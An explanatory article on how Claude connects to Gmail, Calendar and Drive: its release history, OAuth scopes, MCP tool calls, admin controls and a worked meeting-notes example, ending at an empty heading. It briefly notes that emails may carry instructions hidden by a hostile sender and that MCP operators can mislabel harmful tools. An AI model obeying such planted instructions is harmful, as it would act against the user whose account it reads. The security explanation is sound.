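# Claude's integration with Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar

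## What Anthropic released and how it has grown

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can work with a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar. These are part of Google Workspace, Google's set of office services, which also includes Drive for file storage, Sheets for spreadsheets and Slides for presentations. A user who connects a Google account can ask Claude about the account's contents. According to Anthropic's support page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can also write and send email, change appointments, and create, edit, move and share files.

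The first version could do much less. *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of it, describes a user who asks Claude to gather last week's meeting notes, find the action items in the email threads that followed, and search related documents for background. Claude does the searching, so the user doesn't have to find each file and message and copy it into the chat. It answers with citations so the user can check where each point came from. Anthropic promised that this would save hours of manual work but gave no measurements.

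### How Claude handles a request

Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its output one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of one. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in its context window, which holds the user's question, the conversation so far and any material other software has added. Developers measure the window's limit in tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a window of one million tokens, in beta, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Since November 2025, Claude has also summarized the earlier part of a chat when the conversation nears its limit. Years of email can still exceed a window of that size, so Claude has to search the user's mailbox for the relevant messages and fetch only those.

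Claude works with Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. A connector gives Claude access to an outside service's tools (Anthropic at first called this an "integration"). Anthropic's *Gmail* directory entry lists 24 tools, including search_threads, get_thread, create_draft, reply, forward and send_message.

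For the meeting example, the model might first call search_threads with the project's name and last week's dates. The connector runs the search in Gmail and returns the matching threads, which enter the context window as text. The model picks a promising thread and calls get_thread to read it in full. If someone in that thread mentions a planning document, the next call may go to Drive. Once the model has enough material, it writes the answer. A language model that makes tool calls in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result, is called an agent.

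Claude uses the same loop whether it reads or acts. A call to send_message has the same general form as a call to search_threads but a different effect on the account. Anthropic could therefore turn a search aid into an assistant that sends mail largely by giving it more tools.

### The April 2025 release

On April 15, 2025, Anthropic announced the Google Workspace integration, which added Gmail and Calendar to Claude's existing link with Google Docs. It also announced Research, a feature that runs many linked searches over the web and the user's connected accounts, then writes an answer with citations. Anthropic suggested, for instance, that parents could have Claude scan their email and calendar for commitments while it searched the web for updated school calendars and local events.

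All paying users could try the Workspace integration, which was in beta. Research was at an earlier stage of testing, and Anthropic opened it only to subscribers on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil. A subscriber on Pro, the cheaper individual plan, could therefore ask Claude to search a mailbox but could not start a Research task on it. Anthropic's *Using Research and Google Workspace* confirms that the same terms applied in May 2025.

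On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to allow Google Workspace access before individuals could connect their accounts. Enterprise administrators could also turn on cataloging, a specialized index of the organization's documents that helps Claude find material in them. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude can now read your emails* noted that Anthropic's announcement described security controls for Enterprise customers but did not explain whether other users could keep Claude away from sensitive information in an email or document.

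### From reading to acting

Claude's access to Google Workspace then grew in stages over about a year and a half.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Claude searches and reads Gmail, Calendar and Docs |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Claude drafts emails and creates, changes and deletes calendar events |
| February 2026 | Free users gain connectors |
| August 18, 2026 | Claude sends, answers and forwards Gmail messages, and shares, moves and trashes Drive files |
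| October 6, 2026 | Claude edits Docs, Sheets and Slides directly |
| By late November 2026 | Claude opens email attachments of up to about 12 MB |

The read-only period lasted until at least December 2025, when Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* still said that Claude could not create or modify emails and calendar events through the integrations. Some users had ways around this limit that did not use the Google connectors. From September 3, 2025, Claude's phone apps could draft calendar events through the phone's own software. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its experimental Chrome extension, which clicks through websites much as a person would, had become better at navigating Gmail and Google Calendar.

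The addition of drafting and calendar changes is the only step without a firm date. It must have come after the December 2025 instructions and before sending arrived in August 2026. Anthropic's release notes, which run from August 2025 to November 2026, have no entry for it, but they also omit the August and October 2026 changes, so the missing entry means little. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* described a connector that already helped users manage their inbox, calendar events and Drive files and lacked only the ability to send. The software vendor Fyxer described the same stage on its blog, in which Claude put a draft in the user's Gmail account and the user had to open Gmail and send it.

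Two events in that interval might bear on when Anthropic switched drafting on. Business Today (2026) reported that on February 24, 2026, Anthropic launched tools for Claude Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, that connected directly to Gmail and Google Drive. But live access to a mailbox does not necessarily include drafting. In May, Google (2026) opened a preview of its own Workspace server for AI agents, with tools for drafting in Gmail and managing calendar events. These tools look a lot like what Claude's connector had before August, but that does not show that Anthropic used Google's server or when it added drafting.

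On July 7, 2026, Anthropic gave the Microsoft 365 connector tools to draft, send and organize email, manage calendar events, and create and update files. Claude gained the ability to send email in Gmail six weeks later. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* that users could ask Claude to answer an email, and it would write and send the reply. Claude asks for the user's approval before sending unless someone has changed that default, which is not clear from the headline of Schoon's article.

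The public response was mixed. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* quoted one user who feared that Claude would invent something in a message to a client and expose costs or another client's intellectual property. A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* recommended trying the feature before relying on it and having Claude ask before every message.

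The October 6 release let Claude work directly in Google files. *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced two products that are easy to confuse. The add-on, Claude for Google Workspace, opens Claude in a sidebar inside a Google file, where it can see which text, cells or slides the user has selected and change them. By default, it asks first. With the new Docs, Sheets and Slides connectors, the user stays in Claude and pastes a link or asks for a new Google file. On supported setups, the user can watch the file change in a pane beside the chat. Anthropic recommends the connectors for new files and for work that spans several files.

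Franzen (2026) noted in *You can now open Claude directly in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides* that other companies' add-ons had already brought Claude models into Google's programs, and that Claude's connectors could already operate on files in Drive. The new features were Anthropic's own add-on and live editing alongside the conversation.

In late October 2026, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still said that Claude could read only the metadata of Gmail attachments, such as the file name. By late November, Anthropic had revised the page to say that Claude could open the attachments themselves.

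### Who can use it now

Anyone with a Claude account, including a free one, can connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The add-on for Docs, Sheets and Slides requires a paid plan (Pro, Max or Ultra for individuals, Team or Enterprise for organizations). Anthropic charges nothing extra for it. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the organization's account must enable the connectors before members can use them.

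Anthropic's support page indicates that free users can send email through the Gmail connector. In both its October and November versions, the company opened the Gmail, Calendar and Drive connectors to "all users" and listed sending among their functions, with no exception for free accounts. In August 2026, Schoon wrote that sending was available only on paid plans, and TechRadar repeated it, but Anthropic's own page is better evidence. It also fits earlier reports. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier as OpenAI prepares to stuff ads* reported in February 2026 that connectors no longer required a subscription, and 9to5Mac named the Google Workspace apps among those that free users could connect.

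Gangwar's article covers both the new Gmail features and a separate post in which Anthropic extended Cowork to phones and the web "across all paid plans." The mistake may have come from applying that condition to the wrong product, although nothing proves this.

Anthropic has added to the confusion with a second guide to the Gmail connector. In it, Anthropic restricts the connector to paid plans and states that Claude cannot create, send or modify email. The second statement is out of date, since the connector's published tools include send_message. Anthropic apparently updated the plan names in the guide and left the rest, because the guide mentions the Ultra plan, which Anthropic separated from Max only around the end of October 2026. Since the guide is wrong about sending, it is also a poor source on which plans allow it.

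Paying users have the newest connectors, the separate ones for Docs, Sheets and Slides, but it is unclear whether free users do. The support page's statement about "all users" covers Gmail, Calendar and Drive but not these connectors. Anthropic's October announcement limits the add-on to paid plans but doesn't specify which plans include the connectors.

### Google's several roles, and the rival assistants

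Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Google held 13.4% of the company, a stake worth about $147 billion at the offering price, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). That was slightly below the roughly 14% that Fortune (2026) had reported in June from court documents. The stake gives Google little formal control. Its shares carry no vote, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters. Google has more influence as a supplier. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with it between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses everything it pays for. The integration also depends on Google's services,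 and Google sets the quotas on how often Claude may call them. So far Google has encouraged this access, and its setup guide for the Workspace server lists Claude among the applications that developers can connect. But Google also sells its own assistant, Gemini, which is already built into Workspace and can draw on Drive, Gmail and the web while it edits a document. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

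Microsoft also both relies on Anthropic and competes with it. Its assistant Copilot can carry out multi-step edits inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Franzen reports that, according to Microsoft, this editing uses Anthropic's models. Anthropic sells Claude directly to users of the same three programs and has a version for Outlook in beta. OpenAI and Meta also offer assistants that can work through a user's connected accounts. xAI's *Google Workspace Add-on* also puts the company's chatbot, Grok, in the sidebar of Google's programs, beside an open document, spreadsheet or presentation. Users can install it free from Google's marketplace.

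## How Claude gets access to a Google account

Google does not let Claude search a mailbox until the mailbox's owner agrees. The owner does this through OAuth, a sign-in standard by which a user grants an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. The app receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents to Google with each request. (These tokens have nothing to do with the units of text that a language model processes.)

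### From "Connect" to the first tool call

The user selects Gmail in Claude's directory of connectors and clicks the button to connect. Claude sends the user to Google's sign-in page and gives Google its client ID and a list of the permissions it is requesting. Google's *Manage OAuth Clients* compares the client ID to a username for the app. The user signs in on Google's page, so Anthropic never receives the password. Google then shows a consent screen with the requested permissions, which the user accepts or declines.

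If the user accepts, Google sends the browser back to Claude with a short-lived authorization code. Claude's servers exchange this code for an access token. They prove that they belong to the registered app by including a client secret, which works as the app's password. Google also checks the return address against those the developer registered and stops with an error if none match. Without this check, an attacker could copy Claude's client ID, send people to Google's real consent screen and collect the codes at another site.

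The access token expires after about an hour, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen one. To keep working longer, an app needs a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. Google issues a refresh token only if the app asked for offline access in its original request. Otherwise, users have to sign in again every hour. A stolen refresh token is more dangerous than a stolen access token because a thief can use it to get new access tokens.

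Back in Claude, the connector appears as "Connected", and the user can switch it on in a conversation. If the user asks what is on their calendar tomorrow afternoon, the model writes a tool call, and Claude may ask the user to allow it once or always. Software then attaches the access token and sends the call.

Switching the connector off in a conversation leaves Claude signed in to Google. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the user signs Claude out by selecting "Disconnect" on the connector's page. A separate "Remove" option takes the connector off the user's Claude account. The user can also delete the connection in their Google account's settings, which Anthropic suggests when reconnecting fails. Deleting it there is the safer way to make sure Claude's access has ended, because Anthropic does not explain whether "Disconnect" cancels the permission at Google or only discards Claude's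 tokens.

### What the scopes allow

Each permission in an OAuth grant is called a scope. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they need, partly because users are more willing to accept limited, clearly described requests. But Gmail's scopes do not divide access the way a user might expect. The table draws on a guide from Nylas, which sells email and calendar software to developers.

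| Gmail scope | Read the mailbox | Write drafts | Send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that reads mail and drafts replies, but leaves sending to the user, can work with the scopes gmail.readonly and gmail.compose. Google tells developers to request both scopes for its own Gmail server. Because gmail.compose covers sending as well as drafting, the consent screen can mention sending even when the product cannot send mail. In June 2026, for example, Google's server had a tool for creating drafts but none for sending them.

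Google's setup instructions recommend that developers use the gmail.compose scope, but the drafting tool also accepts a narrower one, gmail.drafts.create, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail.

The consent screen therefore shows the most an app could do with the account, which may be more than the app does today. If a user has already granted gmail.compose, the app's developer can add a send button later without requesting another permission from Google. Anthropic tells users of Claude's Gmail connector to expect Google's screen to mention sending. By default, Claude asks before it sends an email, but the OAuth grant does not enforce this.

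Anthropic's setup pages do not list the scopes that Claude's ready-made Gmail connector requests. Those scopes are probably broader than the two in Google's instructions, because the connector has tools for labeling messages and moving them to the trash, and Nylas gives gmail.modify as the scope for updating or deleting messages.

Google's classification suggests that an app that can only read email is riskier than one that can only send it. Google's *Restricted Scopes*, a list of the permissions it treats as most sensitive, includes gmail.readonly and gmail.compose but not gmail.send. An app that can only send could embarrass the user or write to strangers in the user's name, but an app that can read can see years of private correspondence and any password-reset links that arrive while it is connected.

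A missing scope can also disable a feature. Google says an AI agent can schedule meetings through its Workspace servers, but the Calendar scopes in its setup instructions only allow reading. Nylas lists a different scope, calendar.events, for creating or changing an event. A developer who requests only the scopes in Google's instructions would likely get an assistant that can find free time but can't schedule a meeting.

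### Google's servers for AI applications

Once Claude has a token, it needs information about which requests it can make and how to make them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, gives AI applications a common way to discover and call the tools of an outside service. An MCP server accepts calls from the application in the standard form, passes them to the service and puts the results into a form the application can use.

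Google runs separate MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Classroom, plus one for contacts and profile information. Each server has its own address, tools and scopes, so a user can connect Calendar without giving Claude access to Gmail.

An application such as Claude, which MCP calls a client, starts by sending the server a request named tools/list. The server returns the name of each tool, a description of what it does and the inputs it accepts. The model relies on these descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. To use one, the client sends a second kind of request, tools/call. If a user asked what was on the calendar for Monday, December 7, the central part of the call might look like this:

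```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": {
      "startTime": "2026-12-07T00:00:00",
      "endTime": "2026-12-08T00:00:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The access token is sent separately, in the request header. The server checks it, looks up the events and returns their titles, times, places and attendees. Much of the description of list_events in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Calendar is advice for the model, such as to set a start and end time only if the user named a period, and to leave out the time zone unless the user mentioned one. If the model gives no dates, the server returns events for the next seven days from the user's main calendar.

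Google also labels each tool by risk. It marks list_events as read-only and create_draft as a tool that changes the account but destroys nothing. A client can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, although Google notes that most clients treat them as untrusted. That caution makes sense, because each server's operator writes its labels, and a malicious operator could label a harmful tool as harmless.

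Developers can connect Claude to Google's servers themselves. They create a project in Google Cloud, turn on the server for each product, set up a consent screen and register an OAuth client, the identity their app uses to make requests. They then enter the server's address, client ID and client secret in Claude's form for custom connectors. This requires a paid Claude plan. With one of Claude's ready-made connectors, the user only has to sign in to Google.

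### Who runs the ready-made connectors

Anthropic says that "Google builds and runs the connector" for Drive, but it doesn't say the same about Gmail or Calendar. The Gmail connector started out as Anthropic's own. In 2025, Anthropic had its own Gmail server at an address on Claude's website, with "Made by Anthropic" at the foot of the page (Anthropic, 2025).

Google appears to have taken over since then. One sign is that the ten tools listed in Google's *MCP Reference* for Gmail in June 2026 all appear under the same names among the 24 in Anthropic's directory entry. Similarly, the nine tools in Anthropic's *Google Calendar* entry include list_events, search_events and list_calendars, all of which Google mentions in its Calendar documentation.

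Three outside accounts also name Google as the developer of the Gmail or Calendar connector. *I tried retrieving schedule items with Google Calendar connector in Claude Code* (kasama, March 2026) says Google developed the Calendar connector. *Gmail Connector Risk*, a profile by the security firm PromptArmor, lists Google as the Gmail connector's author and March 18, 2026, as the date it was added. Drag, a software vendor, reports that Google made Claude's Gmail connector and that it uses the same address as Google's public server. All three could have taken the attribution from Anthropic's directory, so they may not be independent confirmations.

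Claude's ability to send email is harder to explain. Drag notes that in October 2026 the Gmail tools Google documented for developers still did not include one for sending, while Claude's connector has send_message, reply and forward. Google may give Claude a larger set of tools than it offers to the public. It already has two sets of tools for Calendar, which its *MCP Reference* lists at separate addresses, one public and one for a "self-mode". Alternatively, Anthropic may have added its own code. Google most likely runs the Gmail and Calendar connectors, but neither company has confirmed this in its documentation for them. It is also uncertain who runs the newer connectors for Docs, Sheets and Slides. They use the same registered Google app as the Drive connector, which identifies the app that asks for permission but not the company that wrote the server.

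Claude could create, update and delete events through the Calendar connector by March 8, 2026, months before it could send email that August. The March account by kasama describes a test that needed only reading, so kasama blocked those tools in Claude's settings.

If Google runs a connector, Google decides which tools it offers. Anthropic still operates the app that asks for the user's permission and controls when Claude stops to ask for approval. In its directory, Anthropic warns that it does not control which tools outside developers provide and cannot guarantee that those tools won't change.

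### Google's setting for AI agents

Google now requires developers to select "Use this client for an AI-powered agent" in its settings for any OAuth client that calls the Workspace servers on behalf of a signed-in user. Otherwise the servers may reject the client's requests, even if the user has consented and the token is valid. Google's instructions for the Gmail server did not yet include this requirement in August 2026.

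Some companies have a single app that does both kinds of work, such as a sales program that syncs contacts and also has an AI assistant. Google tells them to create a second client for the assistant and keep the original for everything else. This separates the two in Google's systems, so a company could in principle cut off the assistant without breaking the contact sync. The setting doesn't expand what the app may do, which still depends on the scopes. Developers declare for themselves that their software is an agent, and Google's instructions don't describe any test of whether it is.

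Service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person, are an exception. A company's Google administrator can let one act on behalf of employees without asking each of them to consent, an arrangement Google calls domain-wide delegation. Service accounts do not have the agent setting, so Google relies on the limits the administrator has set. Google's servers still return a request for human confirmation when a service account makes a sensitive call.

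### Controls in an organization

Several people help decide whether an employee can use Claude with a work account. For example, a law firm might want its paralegals to use Claude to search their email but not to send any.

The firm's Google administrator may have to approve Claude before an employee can connect it. If Google blocks the connection, the employee sees a message that the institution's administrator needs to review the app. The administrator then finds Claude in Google's controls for outside apps and marks it "Trusted", which takes effect in about 15 minutes. Searching Drive and editing Docs, Sheets and Slides all go through one registered app, called Claude for Google Drive, so an administrator who approves it for search also approves it for live editing.

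The firm has finer control in Claude, where the owner who enables its connectors could turn on Drive but leave Docs, Sheets and Slides off. The owner also decides whether members may let Claude send messages or share files without asking them each time.

The firm needs an Enterprise plan to give paralegals different access from partners. Since May 28, 2026, Anthropic has let administrators on that plan choose which connectors, and which tools within them, each custom role can use. The firm could give paralegals search_threads and get_thread but withhold send_message, reply and forward. Since June 2, the firm can also delegate some administrative tasks to people who are not owners.

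Finally, each paralegal signs in with a personal work account and approves Google's consent screen. In Claude's settings, the paralegal can then set each tool to run freely, require approval or stay blocked. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* also describes a managed sign-in, for connectors that support it, in which the company's identity system authenticates employees so they can skip the consent screen. It is unclear whether Google's connectors do.

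How much protection each control gives depends on where it applies. A custom role removes the send tool from Claude but does not reduce the permission the paralegal granted at Google. If someone stole the paralegal's token and used it outside Claude, only Google's scopes and the administrator's settings would limit what they could do.

### A shared account in Slack

Anthropic promises that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions", so users cannot reach anything through Claude that they couldn't already open in Google Workspace. For a personal connector, OAuth supports this because the token represents one Google account, and Google applies that account's permissions to every call. If a colleague shares only free and busy times, Claude gets only those. If the colleague gives the user read access to the calendar, Claude sees private events with their details hidden, as the user does.

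Claude can often do less than the user, because a scope or a tool is missing, but it should not be able to do more. This limit applies at the moment Claude reads something. If a colleague later withdraws the user's access to a document, the user can no longer view it in old conversations, but the conversation history remains, including whatever Claude wrote about the document.

The promise depends on Claude using the account of the person asking. With Claude Tag, it can use someone else's account. Anthropic launched Claude Tag on June 23, 2026, for Team and Enterprise plans, and it is still in beta. It puts Claude in channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, where employees can give it tasks. An administrator can connect Drive, Calendar and Gmail to it for everyone. This connector is separate from the personal ones and calls Google's ordinary programming interfaces directly.

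Suppose a finance director sets up the shared connector and signs in with her own account. An intern in a Slack channel asks Claude what the company plans to spend on salaries next year. Claude searches the director's Drive, finds the budget and answers in the channel, even though the intern doesn't have permission to open that document. The request carries the director's token, so Google checks her permissions instead of the intern's.

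Anthropic warns administrators that anyone in a channel where the connector is on can have Claude read whatever the connected account can see, and tells them not to connect their own account. It recommends a dedicated Google account for Claude, which starts with no access to company files. The administrator then shares only the folders and calendars Claude needs. Google's audit log also records Claude's activity under that account's name, separate from any employee's.

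A dedicated account removes the worst risk, but the company still has to consider who is in each channel. Sharing a folder with Claude's account amounts to sharing it with everyone who can reach the connector. If the human resources team shares its files so that Claude can help in the team's own channel, people in the marketing channel may be able to ask Claude about those files too. This is more likely by default, because the first Google credential an administrator adds for a service works in every workspace and channel as soon as it is saved, unless the administrator restricts it beforehand. The sign-in form doesn't let the administrator choose scopes, so the administrator has to control access by limiting what the account can see and where the connector is on.

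A service account gives the administrator more control over scopes. The administrator enters the scopes the connector should request, and Google refuses to issue a token if the company's delegation settings do not cover all of them. But to read Workspace data, the service account has to act as a particular user, whose email address Anthropic asks for in the setup form. If that user is the finance director, an intern using the connector can still see her budget, within the scopes the administrator chose. Anthropic keeps the account's key away from the model and its isolated environment, and adds it only as a request leaves for Google. This makes the key harder to steal but doesn't stop an authorized request from someone who shouldn't see the data.

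Employees can avoid the shared account by using their own connectors. In a private Slack conversation with an employee, Claude uses that employee's personal Google connector. If the employee allows it, Claude can also use the connector for their own tasks in a channel. Google then checks that employee's permissions, but colleagues may still be able to read the answer. Claude asks the employee to review some results before posting them.

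## How Claude searches and reads email, documents and calendars

Suppose a user named Priya has connected Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive to Claude. On Monday, December 7, she asks: "Collect last week's meeting notes and list my action items." She had five meetings last week. Her colleagues took notes in Google Docs, and a few tasks came up only in follow-up emails. Claude has to find the notes and emails, read them, and pick out Priya's tasks.

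Anthropic does not publish a record of how Claude handles such a request, and Claude may handle it differently each time. But Anthropic's directory entries for Google Drive, Gmail and Calendar list tools under the same names that Google uses in its developer reference. Google specifies what each tool accepts and returns, so we can work out a likely sequence of tool calls.

### From the calendar to the answer

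A sensible first call is list_events, because the calendar shows which meetings took place. Claude has to turn "last week" into dates, here November 30 to December 7. If it left them out, the tool would return the coming week's events, and Claude would look for notes from meetings that haven't happened yet. Each event includes the basic details, a description and links to any attached files. Google also flags the attendee entry that belongs to the calendar's owner, which helps Claude work out whom "my" refers to. The same entry records whether Priya accepted or declined. Claude might therefore skip a meeting she declined and miss any task her colleagues gave her there.

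Suppose two of the five events have a notes document attached. Claude now has each document's title and web link, but Google requires a file ID for reading, and the ID must come from one of Drive's search or listing tools or from the user. So the model calls search_files, which it needs anyway for the other three meetings. Its query might be:

```
title contains 'notes' and modifiedTime >= '2026-11-30T00:00:00Z'
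```

Drive returns a list of files, each with an ID, title, owner, dates, link and snippet of the content. The model compares these with the calendar. "Budget review notes", last changed on Tuesday afternoon, fits Tuesday's budget review, while "Release notes 4.2" is probably unrelated to any meeting. If a meeting has no match, the model can search again for the meeting's name in both the titles and text of documents.

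Claude then calls read_file_content on each of the five documents to get its text. Google instructs the model to include comments when a user asks about action items, so Priya's wording affects whether Claude requests them. Each comment thread is marked open or resolved, so Claude can leave out a task that someone has already closed.

Claude has to search for the files first to get their IDs, but it can then request all five reads together because none depends on another. *MCPAgentBench* (2025), a test of how models use tools over MCP, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran calls in parallel wherever possible and was the most time-efficient of 11 models.

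Next comes the email. Gmail's search tool does not take questions in ordinary English, so the model has to translate its question into Gmail's search syntax. To find messages that mention either of two meetings, it might write:

```
{"budget review" "website launch"} after:2026/11/29
```

The query has no end date because a follow-up could have arrived over the weekend or that morning. Google returns up to 20 threads by default, and at most 50 at a time. The result includes each message's sender, recipients, date, subject and a snippet, but not its full text.

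Suppose twelve of the threads look relevant. Claude calls get_thread for each one and receives the plain text of every message, including any instructions a hostile sender has hidden there. In one thread, a colleague asks Priya to send a supplier the revised contract by Wednesday. Google also supplies the names from the message headers and advises Claude to use them instead of guessing a name from an email address. If Claude guessed, it could give Priya a task meant for someone else whose address also contains "pshah".

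In Google's examples, the model also searches first and then opens what it finds. To answer a question about Ariel's last email, it calls search_threads and then get_thread. *AgenticRAG* (2026), a design for searching company documents, similarly tells its model to open the full file when the search snippets are insufficient.

What Claude finds depends heavily on which search results it opens. If a colleague put Priya's task in the fourth paragraph of a message about office parking, the snippet may mention only parking, and Claude may never read the rest. Claude also has to decide when to stop searching. Google's tools indicate when a search has more pages of results, but not when a different search would have found another task.

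### Room in the context window

Everything Claude retrieves takes up space in the context window. If the five notes run to 2,000 tokens each and the twelve threads to 1,500 each, the total is:

5 × 2,000 + 12 × 1,500 = 28,000 tokens

These figures are illustrative. The lists of events, files and threads add to the total, and everything must fit in the context window along with the conversation and Claude's answer. In ordinary chat, one model does this work in one context window, whereas the Research feature can divide a job among several.

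A single week's 28,000 tokens take up less than 3% of a one-million-token window. A full year at the same rate would come to 1,456,000 tokens, which would not fit. Claude could work through the year in parts and rely on its automatic summaries of the earlier conversation, but a summary might leave out a minor task.

Long documents cause trouble sooner. One set of web pages used to test *AgenticRAG* averaged over 40,000 tokens per page in some subject areas, more than all of Priya's notes and emails together. The *AgenticRAG* system can open part of a long file at a time, but Google's read_file_content accepts only a file ID and a choice about comments, so the model can't use it to request just the last few pages.

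If a team keeps a year of weekly meeting notes in one document, Claude has to fetch the entire file to read last week's entry. Google warns that the text may be incomplete if the file is very large, but does not specify which part would be missing. If the end is missing and the team adds new entries at the bottom, Claude would not see the notes Priya asked for.

### Citations

Claude's answer to Priya might list seven tasks, with a citation for each. Anthropic says the citations identify the emails, calendar events and documents that Claude used, with links to the originals when available. Google's tools supply a link for each Calendar event, Drive file, Gmail thread and Gmail message. Anthropic does not explain how Claude matches a statement in its answer to a particular source.

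An email citation can take Priya directly to the message that contains the task, while a Drive link opens the whole document, so she may have to search for the right paragraph. Either way, she can check whether a colleague really asked her to send the contract and whether the deadline is right. Citations help much less with omissions. If Claude never opened the parking email, the answer won't cite it or show that a task is missing. Priya can check for omissions by asking Claude which meetings it found and whether it found notes for each one.

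### Live search and document cataloging

In this example, Google searches the account when Claude makes the call. Cataloging, which Anthropic announced for Enterprise customers in April 2025, instead uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software indexes documents in advance. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's context. Anthropic promoted cataloging as a way to find information buried in long documents or scattered across several files, without the user having to name them.

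According to Anthropic's *Using Google Drive Cataloging on the Enterprise Plan*, the index includes only the text of Google Docs, up to 10 MB. Each user has a separate index that follows their permissions. Edits and deletions may take several hours to show up in Claude, although Anthropic also says on the same page that changes are "propagated promptly".

For Priya, live search is most likely to fail when the search terms differ from the words in the document. A search for titles containing "notes" misses a document called "Tuesday sync", and a search for "action items" misses a list headed "Next steps". The model can try other words, but it has to generate them itself. In Google Calendar, search_events partly solves this because Google designed it to search by meaning, but it covers only the user's main calendar.

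An index could also support search by meaning, commonly through vector search, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Anthropic does not disclose whether cataloging uses vector search, which isn't always better than keyword search. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) compared it with BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by keywords, on questions about a company's internal documents. When each method retrieved ten documents per question, keyword search led to more correct answers and found more of the relevant documents, though vector search may suit broad exploration better.

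*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* also tested a system that explored files step by step, which is closer to how Claude uses live tools. After finding one relevant document, the system could look through nearby files for related ones. It was the only system to find every relevant document for a group of miscellaneous questions. In Priya's case, a similar search might start from the one set of notes Claude has found and locate the rest in the same folder.

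Cataloging has different limitations. If a colleague finished Friday's notes at nine on Monday morning and Priya asked her question at ten, the index might still hold Friday's half-written draft. It would not include her emails, her appointments or any notes saved as PDFs. The software might also retrieve "She'll send the contract" without the earlier line that identifies "she". Listing every task is harder than finding a single answer, because the software selects only the best-matching passages and may miss some tasks.

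It is unclear whether Anthropic still offers cataloging. In December 2025, its instructions described the feature as available on the Enterprise plan. Its November 2026 guides to the Google connectors describe live search and do not mention cataloging.

Anthropic also offers Team and Enterprise customers a shared project called "Ask Your Org". According to Anthropic's *Use enterprise search*, the project answers questions by searching connected services live through MCP calls and does not index their data. An owner must connect a document source and a chat service, but email is optional. If the owner leaves Gmail out and Priya doesn't add it herself, she would get the tasks from her meeting notes but none from her email.

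When results are incomplete, Anthropic advises naming the sources, giving a date range and searching one source at a time. Priya could ask Claude to find the notes from November 30 to December 4 in Drive, then ask separately for follow-up emails. Anthropic has built a similar approach into a set of search commands for Claude. Its *Enterprise Search* describes how Claude splits a question into targeted searches of each source, combines the results, and rates its confidence by how recent and authoritative the sources are.

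If Priya already knows where the notes are, she can add the files to the chat instead of having Claude search for them. Claude then reads their current content from Drive each time she sends a message. Anthropic says Claude receives a Google Doc as formatted text without its images, a spreadsheet with every tab, and a presentation as plain text. For a file over about 10 MB, Claude receives only the name and other details, because Google limits the size of exports.

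### What Claude cannot read

Even if Claude finds the right email or document, it may not receive everything in it. The table, based on Anthropic's and Google's documentation, shows how this could cause Priya to miss a task.

| Where the task is | What Claude receives |
|---|---|
| A PDF attached to an email | The file, if it is under about 12 MB and the necessary settings are on |
| A photo of a whiteboard in a Google Doc | The document's text without the photo |
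| A screenshot in the body of an email | The message's text without the screenshot |
| A video recording of a meeting in Drive | The transcript, if there is one |
| A very long document | Text that may be incomplete |
| An email Priya drafted but never sent | Nothing, unless Claude looks in her drafts |
| An event on a team calendar | Nothing, unless Claude looks beyond her main calendar |

Claude previously couldn't open email attachments. If a colleague sent the minutes as a PDF with the message "Minutes attached", Claude could see that the minutes existed but not what tasks they contained. Claude can now open attachments in chat, but only if the user has code execution and file creation turned on, and the feature isn't available in every organization. It also doesn't work if the organization requires approval for reading email, so a company that adds this safeguard may get less complete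 answers.

Claude does not see images inside a Google Doc, such as a photo of a whiteboard. It may be able to read the same photo if someone saves it to Drive as a separate file, because Google's reading tool accepts PNG and JPEG files. Google does not specify how well the tool handles handwriting.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude can see comments and suggested edits in Google Docs. The help page on the Google connectors says it can see both, while the guide to the Drive connector says it can see neither. Google's reference supports the help page on comments, since it says the Drive tool can return them from Docs, Sheets and Slides, but it doesn't mention suggested edits. Anthropic says the separate Docs connector can work with both, so a team that assigns tasks in comments has reason to turn that connector on.

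An unopened attachment is easier for Claude to notice than a missing image. Claude still has the attachment's file name, so it can warn Priya that it didn't read the minutes. Anthropic does not specify whether the extracted text marks where images were, so Claude may have no sign that a document's whiteboard photo is missing.

### How well models search and read office data

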